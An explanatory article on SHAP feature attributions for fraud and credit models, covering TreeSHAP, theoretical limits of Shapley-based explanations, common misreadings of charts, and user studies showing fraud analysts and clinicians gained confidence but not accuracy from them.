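Many fraud and credit models consist of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the device is new, and ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers. TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid listing every set of inputs. Each path through a tree involves only a few inputs, so the algorithm can move down the tree once and track what share of the sets would reach each end point.

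Lundberg, Erion and Lee reduced the running time from proportional to T × L × 2^M to proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the maximum number of end points per tree, M is the number of inputs and D is the depth of the trees in questions. Their program explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the D² to D.

TreeSHAP doesn't sample sets, so it gives the same bars every time for the same model and settings. It has two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates marginal SHAP values exactly for a given list of background cases. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't need this list. When it reaches a question about an absent input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify this as a biased estimate of the conditional values. Two banks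 with the same model could show their reviewers different bars for the same payment if their software uses different versions.

A third approach is to train a neural network that predicts the bars for each case in milliseconds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for all eight versions so that differences in computing method would not affect the comparison. The network's top input matched that of a long KernelSHAP run about 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 53% for the search counterfactual.

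### What the method guarantees

Shapley's rule is the only one that has all four of these properties, as listed by Olsen and Jullum:

- **Efficiency:** the bars add up to the difference between this score and the starting score.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get equal bars.
- **Dummy:** an input that never makes a difference gets a bar of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model adds up the scores of two smaller models, its bars are the sums of theirs. TreeSHAP relies on this to explain one tree at a time.

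Lundberg and Lee add consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's bar can't shrink. Some older methods for trees lack this property.

These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because they apply to v(S), which depends on the background as well as the model. All three rows of the phone and app table satisfy them. The conditional row gives the app 20 points even though the model ignores it, but this doesn't break the dummy rule, because knowing about the app changes the expected score. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many possible backgrounds make the claim of a unique solution meaningless. This is slightly overstated, because the solution is unique once someone has chosen a background, although the guarantees don't determine which background to use.

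The properties don't concern causes in the world. Some authors call marginal SHAP values "interventional", but as Chen, Covert and colleagues explain, the intervention changes the model's inputs. Changing "new device" to "familiar device" in the data lowers the score but doesn't change whether a thief is holding the phone. The properties also don't concern whether the score is right or whether the chart helps anyone decide. In the Feedzai study, none of the eight versions made reviewers more accurate.

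## When SHAP charts misdescribe the model

A SHAP chart can mislead a reviewer by misdescribing the model, for instance by showing a long bar for an input that had no effect on the model's output in that case. Fixing this requires a different chart. A reviewer may also misread an accurate chart, which calls for better instructions on how to read it.

Researchers have studied the first fault mainly through mathematical proofs. The proofs concern exact SHAP values, so any sampling error is additional. How far each proof applies to a bank's fraud model depends on its assumptions about the model.

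### Opposite models with the same bar

A reviewer who sees "large amount +20" will probably infer that an even larger payment would have scored higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values can't reliably support this kind of inference if the model is flexible enough.

Suppose two models score payments by amount alone. They give the same scores to the background payments, which are all under €1,000, but different scores to payments around €2,000.

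| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at €1,900 | 60 | 70 |
| Score at €2,000 | 65 | 65 |
| Score at €2,100 | 70 | 60 |
| Average background score | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP value of the amount at €2,000 | +45 | +45 |

A slightly larger payment scores higher in Model A and lower in Model B. Their bars are the same because, with one input, the SHAP value is the score minus the model's average score on the background payments. Models that behave the same near a payment can also have different bars. For example, a third model could match Model A around €2,000 but average 40 on the background payments, and its bar would be only +25.

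The theorem covers every method with two properties that SHAP has. The first is efficiency, listed in the previous section. The second is that, if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each bar depends only on its own input's function. Suppose someone uses a rule to judge from the bars whether the score rises or falls with an input, and the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model. The theorem implies that the same rule will be right at most 10% of the time for some falling models. Randomly guessing "rising" 90% of the time, without looking at the chart, would guarantee the same accuracy.

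The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and some background cases lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in almost any way near the case and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. SHAP gives the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it. The theorem doesn't cover yes/no inputs such as "new device" or, strictly speaking, decision trees, because their scores change in steps.

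One objection is that any short summary of a complex model leaves something out, so some pair of models will always share a chart. Bilodeau and colleagues agree, but point out that there is always a pair that differs in exactly what the user is asking about. A more serious objection is that a proof about the worst possible model may not apply to the models that training produces.

To check this, they trained neural networks on five tables of data, including one of credit approvals, and on three collections of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test, and the result was similar whether they changed an input by 1% of its range or by 50%. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change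 in an input), sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably.

A defender of SHAP can correctly object that SHAP values were never meant to predict the effect of a change, which is what these tests check. By definition, a SHAP value compares a case with the average. But people do use SHAP values to predict such effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

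They recommend testing the model directly, by changing an input and recording the new score. In their example, about 20,000 trials would detect sensitivity to small changes in ten inputs more than 90% of the time. By the same formula, five trials are enough for a single input. These detection rates are guaranteed only if there is a limit on how sharply the score can change as the inputs change, so the guarantee doesn't cover tree models, whose scores can jump. For a yes/no input, though, one trial shows what the score would be with the other answer.

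### Long bars for inputs that made no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to using Shapley's rule itself. They look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee the model's result, whatever the other inputs are, and that lose this guarantee if any input is removed. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They found models for which SHAP gives irrelevant inputs more credit than relevant ones.

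A small example, adapted from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, needs only two inputs. Suppose a fraud model gives these scores:

| | Ordinary amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar device | 5 | 85 |
| New device | 65 | 65 |

A large payment from a new device scores 65, and a small one would score the same. If all four combinations of device and amount are equally common, the average score is 55, so the chart divides the 10-point difference between the two features.

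- If the device comes first, the score rises from 55 to 65, and the amount then adds nothing.
- If the amount comes first, the score rises from 55 to 75, the average for large payments. The device then lowers it to 65.
- The device's bar is (10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0, and the amount's bar is (0 + 20) ÷ 2 = +10.

A reviewer with this chart would investigate the amount and ignore the device. Changing the background doesn't necessarily help. If the fixed baseline is an ordinary payment from a familiar device, the device gets +20 and the amount gets +40.

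The chart still satisfies the dummy rule, because the amount makes a large difference for familiar devices, and SHAP counts those situations even though this payment came from a new device. The disagreement is about what "importance" should mean. A reviewer deciding on one payment wants to know what produced this score, and the logical definition seems closer to that. But it only classifies inputs as relevant or not, so an input that matters in one rare combination counts the same as one that matters in most.

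Létoffé and colleagues prove that arbitrarily many models with yes/no inputs and outputs have the problem, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur with any number of inputs. These results answer the possible criticism that such models might be rare. Létoffé and colleagues also show that the problem occurs in models that predict a quantity, including ones whose output changes smoothly, and that the misleading bar can be arbitrarily long. This answers a second possible criticism, that the earlier examples treated category labels as numbers.

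A bank cannot tell from any of this how often it would meet such a model. The main examples assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is far from true of real payments. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of the affected models as a question for further research.

The logical approach also has practical drawbacks. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) favour strict rules as explanations, such as "if the device is new, the score is 65", but they acknowledge that finding these rules takes a lot of computation. The importance measure they proposed in their other 2023 paper requires listing every such rule for a case, which is difficult for complex models.

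*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate bars can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that one shared bar for the group can work. In the previous section's example, the new phone and the newly installed app would share one bar of +40, and nobody would need to decide how to split it.

### What a chart reveals about a complex model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation should tell people something new about the model as well as being faithful to it. Its example is an explanation that only repeats the model's score, which would be completely faithful but useless.

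The test starts with all models of a certain type that would give the sofa payment a score of 65, then keeps only those that would also produce the same bars. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less flexible than the original. The test measures flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in a set can match labels assigned by coin flips.

SHAP fails the test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such trees can divide the data into tiny regions, so matching the bars for one payment doesn't restrict how they fit other payments. SHAP passes for trees with a fixed maximum depth, as long as the test uses enough data points.

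The result depends on what the reader already knows. A shallow tree's chart is informative to someone who knows the tree is shallow, but not to someone who thinks it could have any depth. A bank therefore has a reason to tell reviewers, or at least the people who design their screens, how complex the model is.

The negative result may describe models that few people use, because developers normally limit the depth of their trees. The positive result is also weak. It requires only some loss of flexibility, however small, and the proof for a tree of depth K uses at least 2^K data points, which is more than a million at depth 20. The positive result also concerns single trees, whereas fraud models often add up hundreds. The test therefore doesn't measure how much a reviewer would learn from a real chart.

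### When explanation methods disagree

A reviewer might have more reason to believe an explanation of a case if several methods produced it. How often methods disagree depends on the methods and the model, and on whether one compares the signs of the bars, the top input or the whole ranking.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, in a family of very simple one-input models, SHAP and the gradient have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values, using a class of models (including binary decision trees) for which the exact calculation is feasible. The two sets of values almost never gave the same ranking of the inputs. The second result is more surprising because the software is supposed to approximate the exact values. Both studies used special kinds of model, so neither result is an estimate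 of how often two charts would disagree at a bank.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In Model B, the amount has a bar of +45 because a €2,000 payment scores far above the average, and a negative gradient because a slightly larger payment would score a little less. The reviewer needs to know which of these the card shows.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can also produce markedly different explanations, as Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found in simulations for *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. So a bank could retrain its fraud model and see no change in accuracy, yet its reviewers could get different reasons for the same payment. Developers can also deliberately build a model so that its attributions look harmless.

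### Three misreadings of a correct chart

The second fault, misreading, can occur even when every bar is exact. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. For one 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22, meaning that the patient's age lowers the score relative to the average. The doctor also has a dependence plot, a chart with one dot per patient that shows age along the bottom and its SHAP value up the side. Most patients aged about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise to around zero at age 53. The doctor might draw three conclusions, none of which is valid in general.

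Similar patients do not always have similar SHAP values. They roughly do in the first plot, but not for another model that the researchers trained on the same data, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) with no limit on depth. The researchers picked one patient and the 50 most similar ones. The SHAP values for age were positive for some and negative for others, even among patients of nearly the same age. With a model like this, a reader can infer very little about one patient's bar from another's. A patient's bars add up to the difference between the model's score for that patient and its average score, so they can be stable across similar patients only if the scores are.

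A SHAP plot doesn't reliably show how a patient's score would change if they were older. The 53-year-old has a higher SHAP value for age than the 43-year-old, but this doesn't mean the 43-year-old's score would rise with age. The two patients differ in other ways, and changing one patient's age can change all of that patient's bars. The researchers found a case where the SHAP values for age rose in the plot while the patient's predicted score fell. They suggest that another input, such as exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion), could explain this, since the model might give angina more weight at some ages than at others.

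Some invented numbers show how this works for one patient:

| | At age 43 | At age 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar for age | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Bar for angina | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Sum of the two bars | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The bar for age goes up by 0.1, but the bar for angina goes down by 0.2. If the other bars stay the same, the score falls by 0.1. A doctor who looked only at the plot for age would expect the score to rise.

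Reading the plot as "risk rises with age" makes the same mistake about all patients instead of one. The plot shows how age's SHAP value varies among patients. The model's score also includes the contributions of other features, which the plot leaves out, so the score can follow a different pattern.

The second and third conclusions hold for an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input. Each bar then depends only on its own input, so the plot shows exactly how the score changes with age. The first conclusion can still fail if one of the functions jumps. The fraud model in the sofa example isn't additive, because the device and the amount interact.

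Günther and colleagues consider these conclusions natural, but they didn't measure how many doctors would draw them. A related mistake, treating a SHAP chart as evidence about the world, is better documented. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs near a given case. About 42.5% of the studies treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One took SHAP values as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer.

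In simulations where Wang and colleagues knew the true relationships, the explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. The main cause in the data was correlation between the inputs. Attributions were more likely to match the truth when many equally accurate models agreed on them, so a research team could treat disagreement as a warning. In the heart disease example, the same mistake would be concluding from the −0.22 that being 43 protects a patient's heart. If published researchers with time to think make this mistake, busy reviewers may well make it too, although the review covered only written studies.

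### A card that shows where the chart holds

Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card meant to show the doctor whether the natural reading is safe for a particular patient. The software finds the 50 most similar patients and uses them to define a local region, a range for each input. In their sample card, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and cholesterol of 157 to 325, among other limits. The card lists these ranges next to the patient's score.

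For each input, the card then has a plot with these parts:

- Dots show the SHAP values of the patients in the region, with the patient in question in red.
- A line through the dots estimates how the input affects the score.
- Two dotted lines form an error envelope. To draw them, the software takes each patient in the region, changes only that input, and records how the model's score moves. The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest results.

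Only when the envelope is narrow can the doctor read the line as roughly how the score would change if the patient were older. This check is sensible because it goes back to the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For the patient whose plot rose with age while the score fell, the envelope was wide, so the card would have shown the problem.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values become informative, under the definition in their 2025 paper, when the card adds a limit on how much each bar varies within the region. This requirement is lenient. For a score of 65 out of 100, the limits for all the bars can add up to almost 65 points and the chart still counts as informative. A reviewer would hardly call a chart reliable if its bars could change that much between similar payments, so the amount of variation shown on the card is more useful than the fact that it meets the requirement.

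The region includes both a 29-year-old man and a 62-year-old man, who are not similar patients in any ordinary sense, but a narrower region would contain fewer cases to check. The envelope covers only the patients the software tested, so it isn't a guarantee for everyone in the region.

Nobody has yet shown that the SHAP card helps people. Günther and colleagues built their examples from a public heart disease dataset and a hypothetical doctor. They leave it to future user studies to test how people interpret explanations and whether the cards reduce misreadings. They acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the one they designed for counterfactual examples.

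A full card has a separate plot for every input, which is a lot to read for one patient. The fraud data in the Feedzai study has 54 inputs, and a reviewer with a queue of payments is unlikely to study 54 envelopes. It may be more practical for the software to check the envelopes and leave out any bar that people are likely to misread.

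## What SHAP charts did for fraud analysts

A chart that people can misread might still help them make better decisions. Payment fraud is one of the few fields where researchers have tested this on professionals doing their own job. A retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so researchers can give analysts old payments to review as they would at work, then check their decisions against the known outcomes.

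Researchers have published three such studies since 2021. Staff of the fraud-detection company Feedzai co-wrote all three, and they had little to gain from finding that explanations don't help. Before these studies, a Dutch team tested SHAP charts on students.

### Students judging alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, studied how people decide whether a case flagged by a model is a real hit or a false alarm. In their first experiment, a model flagged people in census data as earning more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates judged whether it was right. The students judged ten people twice, first from the data and the model's confidence score, then with SHAP bars added. They were right 59% of the time without the bars and 61% with them.

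The difference was not significant, but that could just mean the sample was too small, so the researchers added an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, and it ruled out a change of five points or more. The design may have favoured this result, though, because participants had already answered before they saw the bars.

The second experiment avoided that problem. In it, 57 participants, mainly graduate students, judged predictions about pupils' maths results. Each saw bars for one set of pupils but not for another. Again, the bars made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort.

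The SHAP charts did change what people paid attention to. One pupil's chart had a long bar for absences. Of the 29 participants who saw the bar, 11 mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. In the first experiment, some groups wrote that they had used the chart to correct the model. One group thought a confidence score was too low because the chart treated a person's capital gains as evidence against a high income. Designers hope people will use SHAP charts this way, but participants didn't do so often or well enough to improve the results.

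### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) was the first of the fraud studies. Three professional analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer whose fraud system they already used. The system's model decides the clear cases automatically and sends analysts only the uncertain ones. The researchers took 1,300 of these uncertain payments from November 2019, aiming for half to be fraudulent.

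The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs with the largest effect in plain words, and showed those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. TreeSHAP produced some of these lists. LIME and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models, produced the others in the same format.

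| What analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 |

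Half the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The analysts did poorly partly because they approved most payments, perhaps out of habit, since fraud is much rarer in their normal work.

Adding the score made the analysts about a quarter faster but 11 points less accurate. The drop in accuracy (p = 0.08) is significant at the 10% threshold Jesus and colleagues chose, but not at the usual 5%. They suggest the score may have misled analysts because all these payments were close to the model's cut-off, where its score is least certain.

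Adding SHAP to the score seemed to recover 8.7 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. In a simple comparison of the two percentages, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the chart had no effect. That is below the 10% threshold, but the study tested three kinds of explanation, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look good by luck. A common correction multiplies the probability by three, which raises it to about 17%. The explanation groups were also only large enough to detect differences of around 15 points reliably, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 8 or 9.

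The mix of payments also explains some of the gap. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the data-only group and 104 among 196 in the score group. Analysts who approve most payments will be less accurate when more of the payments are fraudulent. If half the payments in each group had been frauds, the same rates would give accuracies of about 60% with data only, 53% with the score and 60% with SHAP.

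The study also shows how much explanation methods differ in a working fraud system. On average, SHAP shared 53% of its six inputs with TreeInterpreter and 41% with LIME. If the retailer changed its explanation software, about half the reasons on the screen would change, even for the same model and payment.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

A retailer loses more from one large fraud than from several small ones. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024; preprint 2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a measure based on money instead of one that treated all mistakes as equal. The retailer, the model and the three analysts were the same, but the payments were new to the analysts. About 15% were fraudulent, which is the real rate. Each group had 500 payments, and analysts could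 escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

The measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

percent dollar regret = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of rejected legitimate payments) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

- Approving a fraud costs 3 times the payment's value. The retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. Lax checks can also attract more fraud and lead to penalties from card processors.
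- Rejecting a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value. The researchers assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer for good. They put the customer's future business at 3 times the payment, so the cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.
- Approving a legitimate payment brings in 4 times its value, made up of the sale and the future business.

The researchers chose these numbers after analysing the data and consulting the analysts. Other plausible values led to the same findings.

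For example, if 15 of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent, the possible revenue is 85 × $100 × 4 = $34,000. An analyst who approves 8 frauds and rejects 10 legitimate payments loses $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4%. A second analyst, who approves 10 frauds and rejects 5 legitimate payments, makes fewer mistakes (15 instead of 18) but loses $3,400, a regret of 10%.

Two groups of payments came with placebo explanations, to test whether the content of an explanation matters. One group came with randomly chosen inputs and the other with irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address.

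| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret (lower is better) | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
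| With random explanations | 9.0 | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7 | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

Regret was 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% with TreeSHAP, which was not a significant difference. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP, taking 67 seconds per payment compared with 51 with the score alone. These times include ten minutes added for each escalated payment to cover the senior analyst's work. Judging by the escalation rates, this added time accounts for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds.

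The groups' accuracy did not match their financial results. The LIME group had the highest accuracy and the worst regret. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, better than any group in the table, so a manager who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the analysts were useless. But that would have cost about 13% in regret if all the payments were worth the same.

These results are limited evidence on fraud detection because only about 75 of the 500 payments in each group (15%) were fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score and 38% with TreeSHAP. That drop would be serious if it were real, but with so few frauds it could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a slight benefit from SHAP.

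### Random reasons did no worse

Regret with random explanations was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no sign that the real explanations led to better decisions than the random ones.

The analysts could tell the real explanations from the placebos, however. They were "sure" of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score, and the real explanations added more than 10 points to that. With the placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the quality of the information much lower. It's somewhat reassuring that not just any list of reasons would have persuaded them, but the explanations they preferred didn't help them decide better.

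Some of the comparisons are unreliable because every analyst went through the screens in the same order. With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't give different people different screens, so they assigned payments to groups at random instead. TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, and the placebos came last. By then, the researchers note, the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, so practice may explain why they were 11 seconds faster with random explanations than with TreeSHAP. A statistical model that adjusted for the analyst and the size of the payment still put the TreeSHAP delay at about 16 seconds, but it couldn't adjust for order because each screen had only one place in the sequence.

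Practice can't easily explain why the analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, though, because the score stage came earlier. More likely, they were getting used to a new display or needed time to read six more lines.

The study included only three analysts, but they were everyone available for this retailer's system, so it represents that workplace well. It doesn't show how new recruits or a differently trained team would respond.

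### Why the two fraud studies disagreed

Seeing the score made analysts less accurate in the first study, and adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second study, analysts were more accurate with the score, and explanations didn't improve their accuracy further.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast to the simplified design of the earlier study. They also wrongly say that it found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score was not significant. The two studies' findings on the value of explanations therefore differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

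The fraud rate is an obvious suspect, but it can't account for the contrast alone. The rates of frauds caught and legitimate payments rejected make it possible to estimate how accurate the analysts would have been in both studies if exactly half the payments had been fraudulent. (This assumes that they would have judged each payment in the same way.)

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
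| Data only | 60% | 65% |
| Data and score | 53% | 69% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 64% |

The score still hurts in one study and helps in the other, and SHAP does the reverse. But each change is smaller than its margin of error, roughly 7 or 8 points in either direction, so chance could have produced much of the disagreement. Analysts could escalate difficult payments only in the second study, which may also have contributed.

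The second study's conclusion about the score was less positive than its accuracy figures would suggest because of the choice of measure. The score raised accuracy by about 6 points, a significant gain, but nearly all of it came from analysts rejecting fewer legitimate payments, and they caught almost the same share of frauds as before. A missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a rejected legitimate payment of the same size, so the improvement in regret was small and not significant.

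### Eight kinds of SHAP chart

Each of the two fraud studies tested only one version of SHAP, so a different version might have worked better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the eight versions listed earlier, which differ in what replaces an absent input. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 participants. Each participant saw cases with different versions and cases without an explanation, in random order rather than the fixed order of the earlier studies.

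The screen was nearly a full rationale card. It showed the model's score, its rank among other cases, a chart with the four longest bars, and short sentences based on those bars, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case data. They then marked the case as a risk or not, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five sets of cases involved payment fraud. The others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. The study therefore provides less evidence about fraud review than the two earlier studies, although the professionals were not noticeably more accurate than the other participants.

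None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but three significantly raised confidence. The researchers report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of feeling strongly confident rise by half, not the percentage of cases. Suppose participants feel strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation. The odds are 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, and a ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1, which means strong confidence in 50% of cases. If participants started at 80%, the same ratio would take them only to 86%.

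| SHAP version | Odds ratio for confidence | Odds ratio for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Conditional | 1.58 | 0.99 |

The confidence effects are too strong to attribute to chance, even with eight versions tested. The accuracy estimates are less certain. For the conditional version, the plausible range is about 0.7 to 1.4, so it could have made participants moderately more or less accurate. There is no sign of a benefit, but the results don't show that the effect is zero.

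Participants found the joint-marginal version the clearest, but it didn't significantly raise their confidence. The usual technical tests of explanations didn't predict which charts people would find clear. One such test removes the inputs with the longest bars and measures how quickly the model's prediction becomes less certain. Participants tended to be less confident when a chart gave most of the credit to a few inputs, although developers often assume that a short list of reasons is easier to use.

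### Confidence is a warning sign

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. This is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure that the sofa payment is fraudulent sees less reason to ring the customer. The reviewer may also defend the decision more firmly if the customer complains, even though it is no more likely to be right.

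But participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, which could include decisions to overrule the model. The ratings also don't measure how often participants followed wrong recommendations. For example, a reviewer could follow 4 of 10 wrong recommendations both with and without a chart, but feel sure about more of them with the chart. Their confidence would rise while their over-reliance rate stayed at 40%.

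Another result is consistent with over-reliance. When the model's score was far from the truth, participants were much less likely to be right (odds ratio 0.19), but their confidence fell much less (0.80). They may have accepted the model's mistakes without noticing. Those cases may also have been hard for people, who would have got them wrong without any AI. The researchers have released the individual reviews, so others should be able to calculate the over-reliance rate directly.

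The second fraud study gives some reason not to treat analysts' confidence as a measure of their behaviour. When analysts saw the score, their confidence rose and they escalated fewer than half as many payments. When they also saw explanations, their confidence rose again, but they didn't escalate significantly fewer payments than with the score alone.

### What the results mean for a bank

A bank that already shows its analysts a fraud score has no good evidence that adding a SHAP chart will help them catch more fraud. This holds for students and professionals, for several versions of SHAP, and whether results are measured in accuracy or money. The evidence that the charts do harm is weaker. The clearest harm is the delay in the second study, but that result comes from three people, and analysts in the first study were about as fast with SHAP as with the score alone.

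SHAP charts could still help modestly, particularly after longer use. The analysts in the second study pointed out that they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment didn't give them. With feedback, they might learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany the model's mistakes.

High ratings from staff would not show that SHAP explanations improve decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five professionals with experience in bank auditing and compliance rated SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions 4.3 out of 5 on average. The analysts in the second fraud study also preferred real explanations to placebos, but they made no better decisions with them.

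Those analysts wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant data, which would save time, and to show how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, had already built something like the second idea. Their software finds past cases with similar SHAP values and shows which were fraud. If most were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert, which the bars alone don't provide.

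Fraud analysts at a large Dutch bank found this display useful and easy to use. The researchers tested its effect on decisions only with simulated users, whose confidence in an alert depended on how many similar cases had been fraud. Matching cases by their SHAP values often worked best in these simulations, but real analysts might ignore the display or read it differently.

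## What explanations did for clinicians

Clinicians' decisions are often harder to score than fraud reviews because nobody can establish, for example, which dose would have been best for a patient. Some clinical studies therefore measure how far an explanation moves clinicians towards the AI's advice, but cannot show whether they were right to move.

### More influence, with or without better decisions

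*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases and made a decision on each one before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Each clinician reviewed six cases with each of three displays. One showed only the system's result, one added SHAP, and one added both SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms.

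| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Trust score | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction score | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine the published averages for residents (doctors in specialist training), fellows and faculty. Clinicians moved furthest towards the advice when they had the clinical explanation, and liked that display best. The clinical explanation always appeared with SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well alone.

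The study's abstract doesn't state whether any of the advice was wrong, and we can't infer this from the weight of advice, which doesn't depend on the right answer. The explanations helped if all the advice was right, but part of the increase was over-reliance if some of it was wrong. The higher acceptance therefore doesn't show that clinicians used the advice better.

A simpler explanation had no such effect in an earlier study. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose an hourly dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They saw only the patient's data for some patients. For the others, they also saw either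 the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation.

The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose using the data alone. When the advice came with an explanation, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors took about as long with the explanation as without it.

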